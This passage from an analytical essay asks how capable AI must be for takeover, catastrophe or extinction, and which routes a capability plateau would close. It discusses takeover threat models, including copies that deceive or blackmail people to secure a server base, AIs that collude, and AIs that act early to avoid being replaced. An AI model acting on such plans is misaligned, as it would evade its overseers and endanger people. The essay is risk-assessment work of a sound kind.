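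(*B* − *F*)/(*S* − *F*).

The invented cases below set *S* at 100.

| The AI's situation | *B* | *F* | Lowest chance of success worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its ordinary work achieves most of its goals | 90 | 0 | 90% |
| The same, but it strongly objects to what would follow a failure | 90 | −100 | 95% |
| It expects its developer to replace it soon | 10 | 0 | 10% |

According to Carlsmith, the best-known arguments for AI takeover, by Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, depend heavily on the assumption that some AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. If an AI is almost certain to succeed, even a slight preference for power is enough reason to try. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI told to make at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has done so. That makes sense only if the takeover carries almost no risk, because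 even a 1% chance of being shut down and losing the paperclip would make it a poor plan.

An AI with many methods to choose from could also get around its own prohibitions, for instance by deceiving people in a way it didn't count as lying. If it could take over only by hacking data centres or lying to its operators, training it not to do those things might well be enough.

In a comment on Carlsmith's post, Matthew Barnett argues that an AI will usually prefer peaceful options, because war is wasteful and risky and the AI could instead sell its services, save the money and legally buy most of what it wanted. Owen Cotton-Barratt replies that Carlsmith's framework already covers this, because a good legal alternative raises *B*. Another commenter, Erich Grunewald, objects that fighting Neanderthals was wasteful and risky for early humans too, and nobody coordinated the effort, yet the Neanderthals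 still died out. Barnett accepts that a population can disappear this way, but not that this generally happens when a more intelligent population has different values.

Barnett's argument is a good reason to doubt that every capable AI would attempt a takeover. But it can't establish a minimum level of capability, because capability doesn't determine the values of *B*, *S* and *F*. The rest of the case for a minimum is about what would happen if an AI did try.

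### AI that out-thinks everyone

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes an AI with cognitive superpowers, which is Level 5 by definition. It could improve its own design, hack computers worldwide, manipulate people, get rich quickly and plan better than any human. It could also invent weapons that were cheap, quick to build and powerful enough to defeat every army.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares respond to the objection that one brilliant mind can't run a planet, and that an AI would first need something like a civilisation, in *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, a page on the website of their book about superintelligence. They argue that the hard part is getting a computer to do something at all, and that doing it a million times follows soon afterwards. Speech recognition needed the most expensive computers available at first, but that didn't last many years. A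 developer can also copy a finished AI at once, while a human takes decades to raise and train.

They also think an AI could use human infrastructure until it had something better. It wouldn't have to invent industrial machines if it could take control of existing ones, and it could use today's robots to build better robot factories.

An AI like this probably could take over. As Luuk points out, cleverness doesn't shorten a six-month experiment. That might slow the AI down, but if nobody suspected it, it could wait six months. The argument gives reasons why Level 5 might be sufficient, but it doesn't establish that Level 5 is the minimum, because a weaker AI could still succeed if it had other advantages. Yudkowsky and Soares don't put much weight on the number of AIs because they expect quality to decide the outcome. If AI stalled before reaching that quality, numbers would matter much more.

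### Human-level AI in enormous numbers

Karnofsky argued in 2022 that AI no cleverer than people could still defeat all of humanity combined. He imagined an AI, built around 2036, that could do anything a person can do while working remotely (Level 3), and calculated how many copies its developer could run.

The calculation uses two estimates based on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Training the AI takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The amount of computing that went into training could therefore run a single copy for

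10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds.

A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is about 300 million years of work, or 300 million copies working for a year. That would be more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's five billion people of working age. The copies could also earn money to rent more computers.

A developer that had spent its whole budget on training might not be able to pay to run all those copies. But once the developer had shown that the AI worked, investors would probably provide as much money again, and running it would keep getting cheaper.

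Several inputs to Karnofsky's estimate of 300 million copies have changed since 2022. Developers now get better results by having a model do much more computing on each task, which leaves less computing for other copies. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* lists fewer simultaneous copies of each new model among the likely effects, and Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the first human-level models would have less impact. If each copy needed 100 times as much computing as Karnofsky assumed, the estimate would fall to 3 million.

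The copies might not stay so few for long. The research group Epoch AI has found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, the decline would offset a 100-fold increase in the cost of each copy in less than two years.

The world also has far more hardware than it did. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* includes an October 2026 estimate that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million agents running at once on the most advanced models, or billions on efficient open ones. That is close to Karnofsky's figure, and almost a decade earlier than his date. But many companies and governments own those chips, whereas his scenario had one developer owning all the copies.

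Estimates for single companies depend on what counts as a worker. Yudkowsky and Soares thought OpenAI was probably running about 200,000 instances of GPT-5 at any moment in August 2025. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated the company's AI workforce at about 7 million by comparing the amount of text its models processed each day with the amount a person gets through by reading, thinking and writing. The two estimates don't necessarily conflict, because one instance can process text much faster than one person. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run a million superintelligent copies on 6% of its computers, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human.

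Karnofsky's assumption that each copy is as capable as a skilled person is therefore now weaker than his assumption about the number of copies. Denain and colleagues counted only the narrow set of tasks that AI could already do. Copies of one model also tend to fail in the same places, so a hundred million Level 2 agents that all get stuck in the third week of a project can't do the work of one competent general staff.

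### What the copies would have to do

Even if Level 3 copies existed in such numbers, they would still be programs on other people's computers. Karnofsky says they would first have to secure an "AI headquarters", a property with servers where nobody could shut them down. They might pay, deceive or blackmail people into renting it for them. Or they might break into the systems of the company that ran them and make it look as if they were doing its work. From there they could earn money, design weapons and build robots until they were strong enough to fight.

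Having many copies makes the plan harder to keep secret. If a million copies knew about it, and each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of giving it away, the chance of exposure would be about 63%. With ten million copies, exposure would be practically certain. But the copies wouldn't all need to know. Karnofsky compares them to people living under an unpopular government, who mostly behave until they see that a revolt might succeed, and then join it quickly. Neither side has experience of such a revolt, so nobody knows how many copies would join or how fast people would react.

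The copies would also have to share the same goals. Karnofsky assumes that they do, and points out that the usual hope for a balance of power between different companies' AIs fails if all the AIs side with each other. Developers train their models in similar ways, which might give the models similar goals. Barnett thinks it more likely that alliances of people and AIs would fight other such alliances, which could be a terrible war but wouldn't be a takeover by AI.

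Running fewer copies of an AI wouldn't necessarily make people safer. Karnofsky cites the researcher Carl Shulman, who compares a world with plenty of computers and few AIs to dry tinder. A single escaped AI could break into servers and copy itself, with few other AIs to get in its way.

If Karnofsky is right, the minimum could be as low as Level 3, provided the copies cooperate and recruit enough people to do the fighting and manual work. At Level 4 they would need far fewer recruits, so the argument becomes much stronger.

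### Conquests with small advantages

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) uses history to argue that an AI might need only a modest advantage to take over. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. About two years later he had brought down the Aztec empire, which had several million people. Francisco Pizarro set out to conquer the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually commanding about a thousand Europeans, had seized key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513, although some of his enemies had more cannons.

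Kokotajlo thinks the conquistadors had better technology, but not by enough to explain their conquests. He adds that they were also more cunning strategists and diplomats, probably because they had experience of conquest and their victims had none. For example, Pizarro seems to have copied Cortés when he invited himself to a meeting with the Inca emperor and took him hostage.

Disease is the obvious alternative explanation. Smallpox spread through Mexico during the war, and a plague and a civil war had weakened the Incas before Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo at first added a caveat that such conquests might only be possible in times of chaos, but withdrew it after reading three long histories. His best evidence is Afonso, who succeeded without a plague or civil war, but Afonso also had the least ambitious aim, since he wanted ports and didn't try to rule whole empires.

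Local allies are more relevant to judging the risk of AI takeover. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, so Spaniards were around 1% of his army or less. He won by joining a rebellion that many of the Aztecs' subjects already wanted, and the Spanish later broke their promises to these allies. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI takeover might look similar, with one group of people following AI advisers to victory over another, and the advisers ending up in charge.

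An important difference from Cortés is that an AI's human allies could switch it off or stop making its parts for as long as it ran on machines that they maintained. People have also imagined AI takeovers for decades, whereas the Inca emperor had no reason to expect a kidnapping.

The conquests do support the idea that the gap between the two sides can matter more than how advanced either side is. An AI somewhat better than every other AI might have an advantage like Pizarro's, while a human-level AI might have no advantage over people using equally capable AI.

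### Authority that people hand over

An AI that people have already put in charge doesn't need to escape or build a headquarters. Sotala lists reasons why an AI's makers might release it or give it power: profit and competition, crime or terrorism, a moral belief that it deserves freedom, confidence that it is safe, and desperation. A dying person, for example, might release an AI in the hope that it would find a cure.

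In one of his scenarios, Google follows a strategy AI's advice on which products to launch. The company grows richer and its actions more questionable, until society can no longer stop it. Meanwhile, code the AI has written quietly sabotages other people's AI projects. To people outside the company, Google appears to be an unusually successful business, so none of them has to knowingly surrender to a machine.

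TakeOverBench's *AIs at powerful positions take over by colluding* outlines how several AIs that people have put into different roles could together deprive humans of control. An AI that managed a bank's payments and another that assigned soldiers to bases could do more together than either alone, even if neither was especially clever.

Authority can replace some skills more easily than others. An AI that already controls a company's money doesn't need to know how to steal it. But it still has to conceal its actions and make long plans, and it still needs a goal that its owners don't share. People could also take the authority back. A suspicious chief executive can cancel the AI's access to the accounts, and an army can stop obeying the AI's orders.

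A takeover that starts this way therefore seems to require at least about Level 3. A Level 2 AI in a critical role could do terrible damage, as Sotala's example of nuclear authority suggests, but it would probably lose control once people responded. Keeping power permanently would take Level 4, as it would for a dictator.

| What the AI mainly relies on | Lowest level for a lasting takeover | Main reason for doubt |
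|---|---|---|
| Better strategy, science and persuasion than anyone else's | Level 5 | It may not need to be this good |
| Huge numbers of human-level copies | Level 3 with many human allies, more plausibly Level 4 | The copies may not cooperate or stay hidden |
| Authority that people have given it | Level 3 to gain control, Level 4 to keep it | People may take the authority back |

These advantages can also add up. An AI just below Level 5, with millions of copies and control of a large company, would be much more dangerous than the table's separate rows suggest.

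### A benchmark for takeover

Two campaign groups concerned with extinction risk, PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, have tried to measure how close AI is to takeover. Their website, announced in *Releasing TakeOverBench.com* (Otto, 2026), tracks dangerous capabilities from a 2023 paper by several AI researchers. The paper listed nine, including hacking, deception, political strategy, long-term planning and self-replication.

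TakeOverBench then links the capabilities to four takeover scenarios. For instance, an AI that used weapons of mass destruction would need situational awareness, long-term planning and hacking skill, among other capabilities. In spring 2026 the site showed a top score of 55% on a hacking test and 61% on a test of machine-learning engineering. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had set the hacking score six months earlier, so neither figure is good evidence of what the models of December 2026 can do.

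A more basic problem is that nobody knows what score would be enough for a takeover. According to TakeOverBench's *AI takes over by self-improving*, takeovers like the one it describes become possible once AI has the listed capabilities. But capabilities come in degrees, and solving 55% of a set of hacking problems doesn't mean an AI is 55% of the way to taking over. The site is more useful as a reminder that takeover needs several skills at once, so an AI's weakest score matters more than its average.

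### Acting early with poor odds

Sotala points out that an AI with rivals might not wait until it was sure of winning. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose it has a 10% chance of success if it acts now. In a year it would have a 60% chance, but only if no rival AI moves first, and there is a 90% chance that one will. Waiting therefore gives it a 6% chance overall, so it does better to act now, even though it will probably fail.

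An AI that expects to be replaced faces the same pressure. In the earlier example, it would accept a 10% chance of success, where a contented AI would require 90%. It might not even aim to rule the world. Sotala mentions an AI that only wants enough independence to protect itself from stronger AIs.

In a scenario called "the wars of the desperate AIs", many groups build systems that are not very capable and don't share human values. Each system reasons that a more powerful one may soon exist, and rebels while it still can. People defeat them all, but some systems do catastrophic damage first because they are good at one dangerous thing, such as biological warfare.

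An AI that fears rivals or replacement might attempt a takeover at a lower level of capability, perhaps Level 2, but it would need to be just as capable to succeed. Failed attempts could still kill ten million people. They could also help humanity if the first ones were small enough to survive and frightened people into improving their defences.

All this assumes that the AI can judge its own chances. A poorly informed one might attack when it had no chance of succeeding, or fail to notice an opportunity. A plateau would also give an AI less reason to hurry, because a much stronger rival would be less likely to appear in the next year.

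### From Level 3 to Level 5

AI that automates AI research could turn a Level 3 system into a Level 5 one, perhaps quickly. In a 2026 post about what AI can do without people, Cotra separates three stages that others tend to treat as one. She defines them by what would happen to a field if all the humans, or all the machines, suddenly disappeared from it.

- **Adequacy.** Without humans the work would slow down drastically, but it wouldn't stop. Farming isn't there yet, because tractors and harvesters would just stand in the fields.
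- **Parity.** Losing the AI would slow the work more than losing the humans would.
- **Supremacy.** The work would go better without humans. Chess has reached this stage, since a person can only get in the computer's way.

Cotra doubted that AI research had reached adequacy when she wrote. She thought teams of agents left alone would get badly stuck within weeks, though she wouldn't have been very surprised to be wrong. She guessed adequacy would come within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year.

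The jump from parity to supremacy is short because AI companies, which now have thousands of researchers, would in effect have millions. That would set off the feedback loop that worries Karnofsky and Anthropic. Cotra expects the resulting systems to need far less data to learn new skills, including controlling robots, so the same process could lead to Level 4.

Whether progress speeds up like this depends on how much faster each new generation makes research and how much harder the next improvement is to find. Suppose the first improvement takes 12 months and each generation doubles the speed of research. If every improvement is equally hard, the improvements take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and so on, and any number of them fit into two years. If each one is three times as hard as the last, they take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down despite the better researchers.

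Computing power may be the larger obstacle. A million AI researchers with good ideas would still have to share the chips needed to test them. A system could also become the best at AI research without being broadly superhuman, because politics and war require different skills.

Some evidence already suggests that AI speeds up its own development. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an AI safety researcher expects progress in 2026 to be a good deal faster than in 2025, partly for this reason. But helping human researchers work faster is still far short of replacing them.

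A plateau at Level 3 rules out the jump to Level 5 by definition, because AI wouldn't have plateaued if millions of Level 3 systems working as AI researchers could build a Level 5 system. Anyone who expects a plateau at Level 3 has to explain why all that extra research wouldn't lead to further progress, for instance because the necessary computing is too expensive or the remaining problems are too hard. A plateau at Level 2 is easier to believe in, since there wouldn't be millions of AI researchers to end it.

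Losing this step matters most to people who think takeover requires out-thinking humanity. An AI that stalled at Level 3 would never be able to do that, so it would have to rely on numbers or authority to take over.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

A takeover doesn't have to end in extinction. Vermeer and two RAND colleagues studied extinction separately, trying to disprove the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. Vermeer explains in Scientific American that they chose to examine nuclear war, pathogens and climate change because people commonly regard these as existential risks.

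For nuclear war, the team considered an AI that a government had given a role in launch decisions, one that deceived the people in charge, and one that gained control without permission. None of these led to extinction. Even if an AI aimed every warhead at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

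The team found pathogens harder to dismiss. They thought someone could probably design a combination that killed nearly everyone it infected, and that AI could help spread it around the world quickly. But some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they heard the news, and the AI would have to find and kill them too. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team could neither show that this was a likely route to extinction nor rule it out.

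The team came closest to disproving its hypothesis with climate change. Carbon dioxide wouldn't cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles, but some industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic the world makes in a year, would leave no habitable place on Earth. The team wasn't sure why anyone would need AI for this. Whoever tried it would have to run chemical plants on a huge scale and hide their purpose from international monitors for a long time.

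The report also considers combined attacks, such as a pathogen followed by nuclear strikes on the survivors. It concludes that extinction isn't plausible in any of the three scenarios unless someone is trying to cause it.

Other researchers are more worried about nuclear war. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reports on a Lancet study that lists malicious use of AI and nuclear war as low-likelihood extinction threats this century. RAND's calculations are a reason to doubt that nuclear war alone would cause extinction.

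### Extinction after a takeover

The Existential Risk Observatory thinks RAND asked the wrong question, because conquerors seldom kill everybody in the country they want. In 1940, Germany forced the Netherlands to surrender by bombing Rotterdam, which killed 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the country's population of nine million. An AI that gained control in a similar way could then take as long as it needed to cause extinction, by any method it chose. It might order some people to kill others, or have them build weapons under a false pretext.

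The Observatory also objects that three people can't list everything a superintelligence might think of. This is true but hard to use, because it would count equally against any reassuring study, however careful. The argument about control is better. Two of RAND's four requirements, control of physical systems and the ability to persuade people or hide from them, are difficult to meet mainly because people are free to resist, which they wouldn't be after a takeover.

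So extinction through takeover needs no special technology, and the minimum capability it requires is mostly what a lasting takeover requires. But the Dutch example makes takeover look too easy, because the Netherlands surrendered to an army that was already inside the country and could stay there. An AI would need something that served the same purpose.

RAND's conclusion that extinction would have to be deliberate is also weaker if an AI controls the world. Such an AI might take over farmland for power stations and data centres and make no provision for people, who might then die out without anyone planning it, as the Neanderthals did.

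RAND's last requirement, that the AI keep running without people, still applies after a takeover. An AI that ruled the world but depended on human workers would need to keep them alive.

### Keeping the machines running

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposes self-sufficiency as a clearer milestone than artificial general intelligence. A self-sufficient population of AIs could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without any humans. In January 2026 she thought such a population might plausibly exist within five to ten years.

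If everyone died tomorrow, power stations would shut down within hours or days, and the data centres that AI systems run on would shut down with them. Solar panels might keep a few servers going for decades, but chips and cooling systems fail, and making new chips takes some of the most complicated factories and supply chains in the world. To keep running without people, an AI would have to mine and refine the materials, build the machines that make the chips, and repair the robots that did all this.

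An AI wouldn't need to copy the human economy exactly to survive. Companies choose methods that make cheap chips in huge quantities, but an AI that only needed to keep itself running could use slower, simpler methods. It could also salvage parts from abandoned cities while it built factories. A single robot would probably wear out before it made much progress, since each replacement it improvised from old car parts would be worse than the last. A few thousand good robots would have a better chance, because they could repair one another and share the work.

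Robots in late 2026 can do set jobs on a production line, but they are far from running the whole line along with the power station and mine it depends on. Self-sufficiency requires at least Level 4, and the robots must be numerous enough as well as capable. Robots could become common for ordinary commercial reasons long before any AI misused them. RAND researchers who studied robotics and advanced AI warn that millions of robots might one day be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries".

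An AI could take over before it was self-sufficient, because it could use payment, deception or force to get people to maintain it. But if it killed everyone before it could maintain itself, it would eventually fail too. Even a Level 5 AI would have this reason to keep people alive if robotics had stalled below Level 4, although it might need only a small part of the population and might not treat them well.

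An AI whose goals didn't include its own survival would have no such reason. But the survivors of its first attack would be scattered and hiding, and the AI would find it very hard to hunt them down after cutting off its own electricity.

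## Which routes a plateau at each height would close

Cappelen and colleagues describe two ways a plateau might save humanity. They start from an argument with two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. The first premise is false if scientists never work out how to build such systems (a "technical plateau") or if humanity bans the research (a "cultural plateau").

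They use "extremely powerful" to mean capable of threatening humanity's survival. Humanity fails to survive, in their sense, if it goes extinct, if its numbers fall drastically for thousands of years, or if people lose the ability to make meaningful choices. A technical plateau therefore means that no AI ever becomes able to cause any of these outcomes, whether terrorists use it or it acts on its own.

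The plateau must also last a few thousand years. Cappelen and colleagues mention two common reasons to expect a plateau: language models may run out of human writing to learn from, and making them bigger may not teach them to plan. Cappelen and colleagues think these reasons may be better evidence about the next few decades than about the next few millennia.

### Two meanings of a plateau

If a plateau means that AI stays too weak to destroy humanity by any route, it closes every route by definition. To recognise a plateau, people would then have to know that progress had stopped below the minimum capability for every route, and they couldn't learn that from flat test scores alone.

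A plateau could instead mean that AI capability stops rising at a measurable level, such as Level 2. Flat test scores would then be good evidence of a plateau, but they wouldn't show that AI is safe without a separate argument about each route to catastrophe.

Similarly, a safe dose of a drug is harmless by definition, but a patient still has to know how many milligrams it is.

A halt in measured AI capability guarantees humanity's survival only if it comes early enough. The plateau objection is tempting partly because "plateau" can mean either any such halt or only one that comes early enough, and it is easy to confuse the two. Someone who notices that AI has stopped improving may then conclude that humanity will survive, even if the halt came too late to guarantee it.

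Haggstrom's *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, a more recent version of the story, defines a plateau by only one route, AI takeover. In it, a technical obstacle stops progress before AI can overpower humanity. Haggstrom takes this possibility seriously because steep growth curves usually level off eventually, though he sees no strong reason to expect it soon. His definition rules out takeover but not a terrorist using AI to make a pathogen, because an AI could be a good biology adviser and still be far too weak to overpower anyone.

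Under Cappelen and colleagues' definition, a stall just short of superintelligence might not count as a technical plateau, because the AI might still be "extremely powerful". They think millions of human-level AIs could threaten humanity if people had put them in charge of much of the economy and many weapons.

They also discuss a weak AI that gives a very powerful terrorist group the little extra help it needs to destroy humanity. They suggest that one could say something other than AI destroyed humanity in this case. This hardly affects their calculations, which can include a separate term for other causes of destruction. But the case matters a great deal to anyone who sees a plateau as a reason to relax, because humanity would be destroyed even though the plateau had held.

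*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) uses Toby Ord's term "existential risk factor" for something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, without being such a catastrophe itself. Weak AI could be a risk factor even if it never became powerful enough to cause an existential catastrophe alone.

### Weak AI used everywhere

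Kate Vredenburgh, of the London School of Economics, draws on Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harms to object that a technical plateau doesn't protect against dangers that build up through use. These dangers come from how widely people use AI and how closely the systems are connected, so they could keep growing after AI stopped improving.

Her example is a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so there were no failures to make regulators tighten the rules. Eventually reserves were so low that the whole system was fragile. No single bank was powerful enough to cause the crisis, so limiting how powerful a bank could become would not have prevented it.

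Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that their long time frame already covers slow dangers. If fairly weak AI led to human extinction over hundreds of years, they would say there had been no technical plateau, because the AI had been powerful enough to cause it. That is consistent, but it makes a plateau almost impossible to recognise, because people could live for a century with AI that never improved and still not know whether they were on one.

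Vredenburgh also wants to count futures in which people survive with miserably low wellbeing. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their definition leaves these out, but question how likely they are. They see no obvious reason why AI systems competing with people for resources would stop once people could barely live.

The most important concession in their reply is that a race to build AI could lead to nuclear conflict between the United States and China without anyone ever building powerful AI. They add that they set out to describe how humanity might survive AI, not to list every way it might fail to. That is a fair defence of their paper, but it leaves a gap in the plateau objection. Such a war could happen under even the strictest technical plateau, because it doesn't require AI to gain any dangerous capability.

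### A model with no risk below transformative AI

Some economists build the plateau objection into their assumptions. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting for faster economic growth. Their model concerns transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people. Such AI would be at least Level 4 on the five-level ladder, and Level 5 for many tasks.

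The model uses four probabilities:

- *p*₁, that transformative AI arrives within the period
- *p*₂, that it takes over if it arrives
- *p*₃, that its goals conflict with human flourishing if it takes over
- *p*₄, that an AI which started with good goals goes wrong later and can't be corrected

The chance of doom, meaning extinction or permanent disempowerment, is then

*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

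If all four are 0.5, the result is 0.125 + 0.0625, or about 19%. Both terms contain *p*₁, so the risk is zero if transformative AI never arrives. Growiec and Prettner assume this and don't argue for it. Their idea of takeover includes people handing over decisions to stay competitive, so the model covers a gradual loss of influence, but only after transformative AI has arrived. They acknowledge that they leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, and that the total risk is therefore higher than their model implies.

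This simplification matters most to people who doubt that transformative AI is coming. One of Growiec and Prettner's illustrations, which they matched to the views of a group of unworried forecasters, sets *p*₁ at 0.2 and the others at 0.1, giving a 0.38% chance of doom. Suppose, to invent a figure, that a future without transformative AI still carries a 1% risk of doom from AI. Such futures are 80% likely in this illustration, so they would add 0.8 percentage points, roughly tripling the total. For someone who thinks transformative AI is 95% likely, the same 1% would add only 0.05 points.

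Treating the risk from weaker AI as zero may be nearly right for extinction, since weaker AI has few plausible ways to kill everyone, but it is a poor approximation for a catastrophe that kills ten million people.

### The routes at Levels 2, 3 and 4

The table shows which routes would stay open if AI plateaued at each of three levels. The entries are judgements based on the minimum level suggested for each route. A plateau at Level 2 would leave AI roughly where it is in December 2026, and one at Level 4 would mean capable robots without broadly superhuman AI. "Open" means a plausible path to the endpoint exists at that level, "closed" means some essential step looks out of reach, and "disputed" means the evidence is mixed or experts disagree.

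| Endpoint | Route | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Misuse | Open | Open | Open | A novice may need only reliable advice, and a state already has experts |
| | War | Open | Open | Open | The weapons exist, and fear or misplaced trust could start a war |
| | Seizure of power | Open | Open | Open | Dictators have killed tens of millions without AI |
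| | Gradual loss | Disputed | Disputed | Open | Weakened societies might collapse or recover, but at Level 4 institutions could neglect people at little cost |
| | Takeover | Disputed | Open | Open | Even a failed attempt could kill ten million, but a Level 2 AI may be too weak to make a serious one |
| Permanent loss of control | Misuse | Closed | Closed | Closed | An attack could do this only by helping another route |
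| | War | Closed | Disputed | Open | One state would need a runaway lead in weapons, and probably robots to build them |
| | Seizure of power | Closed | Closed | Open | Until Level 4 a ruler needs human soldiers and workers |
| | Gradual loss | Closed | Closed | Open | Until Level 4 people can refuse to work or fight |
| | Takeover | Closed | Disputed | Open | Level 3 copies would need many human allies |
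| Extinction | Misuse | Closed | Closed | Closed | Even a terrible pathogen would probably leave survivors |
| | War | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | RAND's calculations leave survivors, but some researchers still list nuclear war as a threat |
| | Seizure of power | Closed | Closed | Closed | The rulers are human and would have to want their own deaths |
| | Gradual loss | Closed | Closed | Disputed | Machines that need no people might crowd them out |
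| | Takeover | Closed | Closed | Open | Until Level 4 the AI needs people to keep its power on |

A plateau at Level 2 would probably close all five routes to a permanent loss of control, but it would not firmly close any of the routes to ten million deaths. Huge numbers of people can die while humans still do most of the world's work, but nobody can rule permanently while relying on human workers and soldiers, who may one day refuse to obey. This difference disappears at Level 4, where a plateau would offer little protection against losing control either.

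Level 3 has the most disputed entries. A plateau there also seems the least likely to last, because AI at that level would provide so many AI researchers.

The table treats the routes separately, but they could interact. A pandemic, for example, might help a small group seize power. Such interactions make little difference to permanent loss of control at Level 2, because the group would still need human soldiers, but they could matter a great deal at Level 4. The routes a plateau closes stay closed only while the plateau lasts.

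### An example with numbers

"Open" and "closed" are crude labels for something uncertain. Let *F* be the chance that a route's minimum lies at or below the plateau, so that the route is open, and let *q* be the risk that it ends in disaster if it is open. The route then contributes a risk of *qF*. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one of them ends in disaster is

1 − (1 − *q*₁*F*₁)(1 − *q*₂*F*₂)(1 − *q*₃*F*₃)(1 − *q*₄*F*₄)(1 − *q*₅*F*₅).

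The figures below are invented and are for a plateau at about Level 2. A disaster means ten million deaths or a permanent loss of control. The figures count only disasters that wouldn't have happened without AI, which is why seizure of power has a low *F* even though dictators have seized power without AI. War has an *F* below 1 because AI at this level might not make a major war more likely, especially if governments believed AI had plateaued and stopped fearing what their rivals might build. Without a plateau, AI eventually passes the minimum for every route and each *F* is 1.

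| Route | *F* | *q* | Risk with the plateau (*qF*) | Risk without it (*q*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 0.6 | 0.05 | 3% | 5% |
| War | 0.7 | 0.03 | 2.1% | 3% |
| Seizure of power | 0.3 | 0.05 | 1.5% | 5% |
| Gradual loss | 0.3 | 0.10 | 3% | 10% |
| Takeover | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1% | 20% |
| At least one | | | About 10% | About 37% |

In this example the plateau removes nearly three quarters of the risk. Most of the reduction is in takeover risk, which falls from 20% to 1%. The combined risk from the other four routes falls only from 21% to 9%. For someone who put takeover's *q* at 2%, the total would fall from 23% to 9%.

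Most people would still find the remaining 10% far too high. But it depends entirely on the invented figures, and anyone who thinks misuse and gradual loss are much less dangerous will get a much smaller number.

Real routes aren't independent, but if the single-route figures stay fixed, dependence between them can't raise the total much. The total is highest if no two disasters ever happen in the same future, in which case the risks add up to 10.6% with the plateau and 43% without it. If the disasters all tend to happen in the same futures, the total could be as low as the largest single risk, 3% with the plateau and 20% without it.

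Links between routes can also raise the single-route figures. A cyberattack that crippled a government could make a coup more likely, and a border war could persuade generals to trust an AI they had barely tested. Such links add to the total only if the first event falls short of a disaster, because the calculation already counts any future in which a disaster has happened.

The routes also share uncertainty about their minimum levels. Whether today's AI can guide a novice through laboratory work and whether it can replace a tax inspector both depend on how reliable it is over long tasks. In the extreme case, a total risk of 10% could come from a 27% chance that every route is open, with a combined risk of 37%, and a 73% chance that none is. Finding out which is true would then be very valuable, because it would move the risk to either 37% or zero.

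Cappelen and colleagues count four protections: technical plateau, cultural plateau, AI with harmless goals, and successful oversight. They avoid assuming that these are independent by estimating the chance that each fails given that the earlier ones have failed. If each has a 50% chance of working when the ones before it have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. Their definition of a technical plateau rules out any risk from AI, so futures with one add nothing to this total. If half of all futures instead had a plateau identified only by measurement, and it left a 10% risk, those futures would add 5 percentage points.

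That sum mixes two endpoints, since the 10% includes catastrophes that humanity would survive. Cappelen and colleagues say that readers who care more about catastrophes, in which AI kills millions, can use the same method. But a technical plateau would then have to keep AI too weak to kill millions, and it may already be strong enough. A reader who switches to catastrophes therefore can't keep the 50% chance of a technical plateau.

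### What keeps changing on a plateau

Both *F* and *q* would change during a plateau. The best models would stop improving, but their prices, their numbers and the ways people use them would keep changing.

| What changes | What it makes easier | What it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Lower prices | Cyberattacks, mass surveillance, replacing workers | Cyberattacks, if defenders can now afford AI too |
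| More copies | Cyberattacks, mass surveillance, takeover from Level 3 up | Cyberattacks, if owners use the copies to fix flaws |
| Open models catch up | Misuse, especially by novices | Seizing power through exclusive access, and war over a rival's lead |
| Better tools | Misuse, replacing workers | Misuse, if the tools detect outbreaks or intruders |
| More authority for AI | War through faulty advice, gradual loss, takeover | None directly |
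| Better defences | War, if a missile shield makes a first strike look possible | Misuse, seizure of power, takeover |

AI would probably keep getting cheaper, though more slowly than it has been. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) illustrates Epoch AI's figure of a 13-fold yearly fall in price with a set of PhD-level science questions. In January 2025, getting 75% of them right cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

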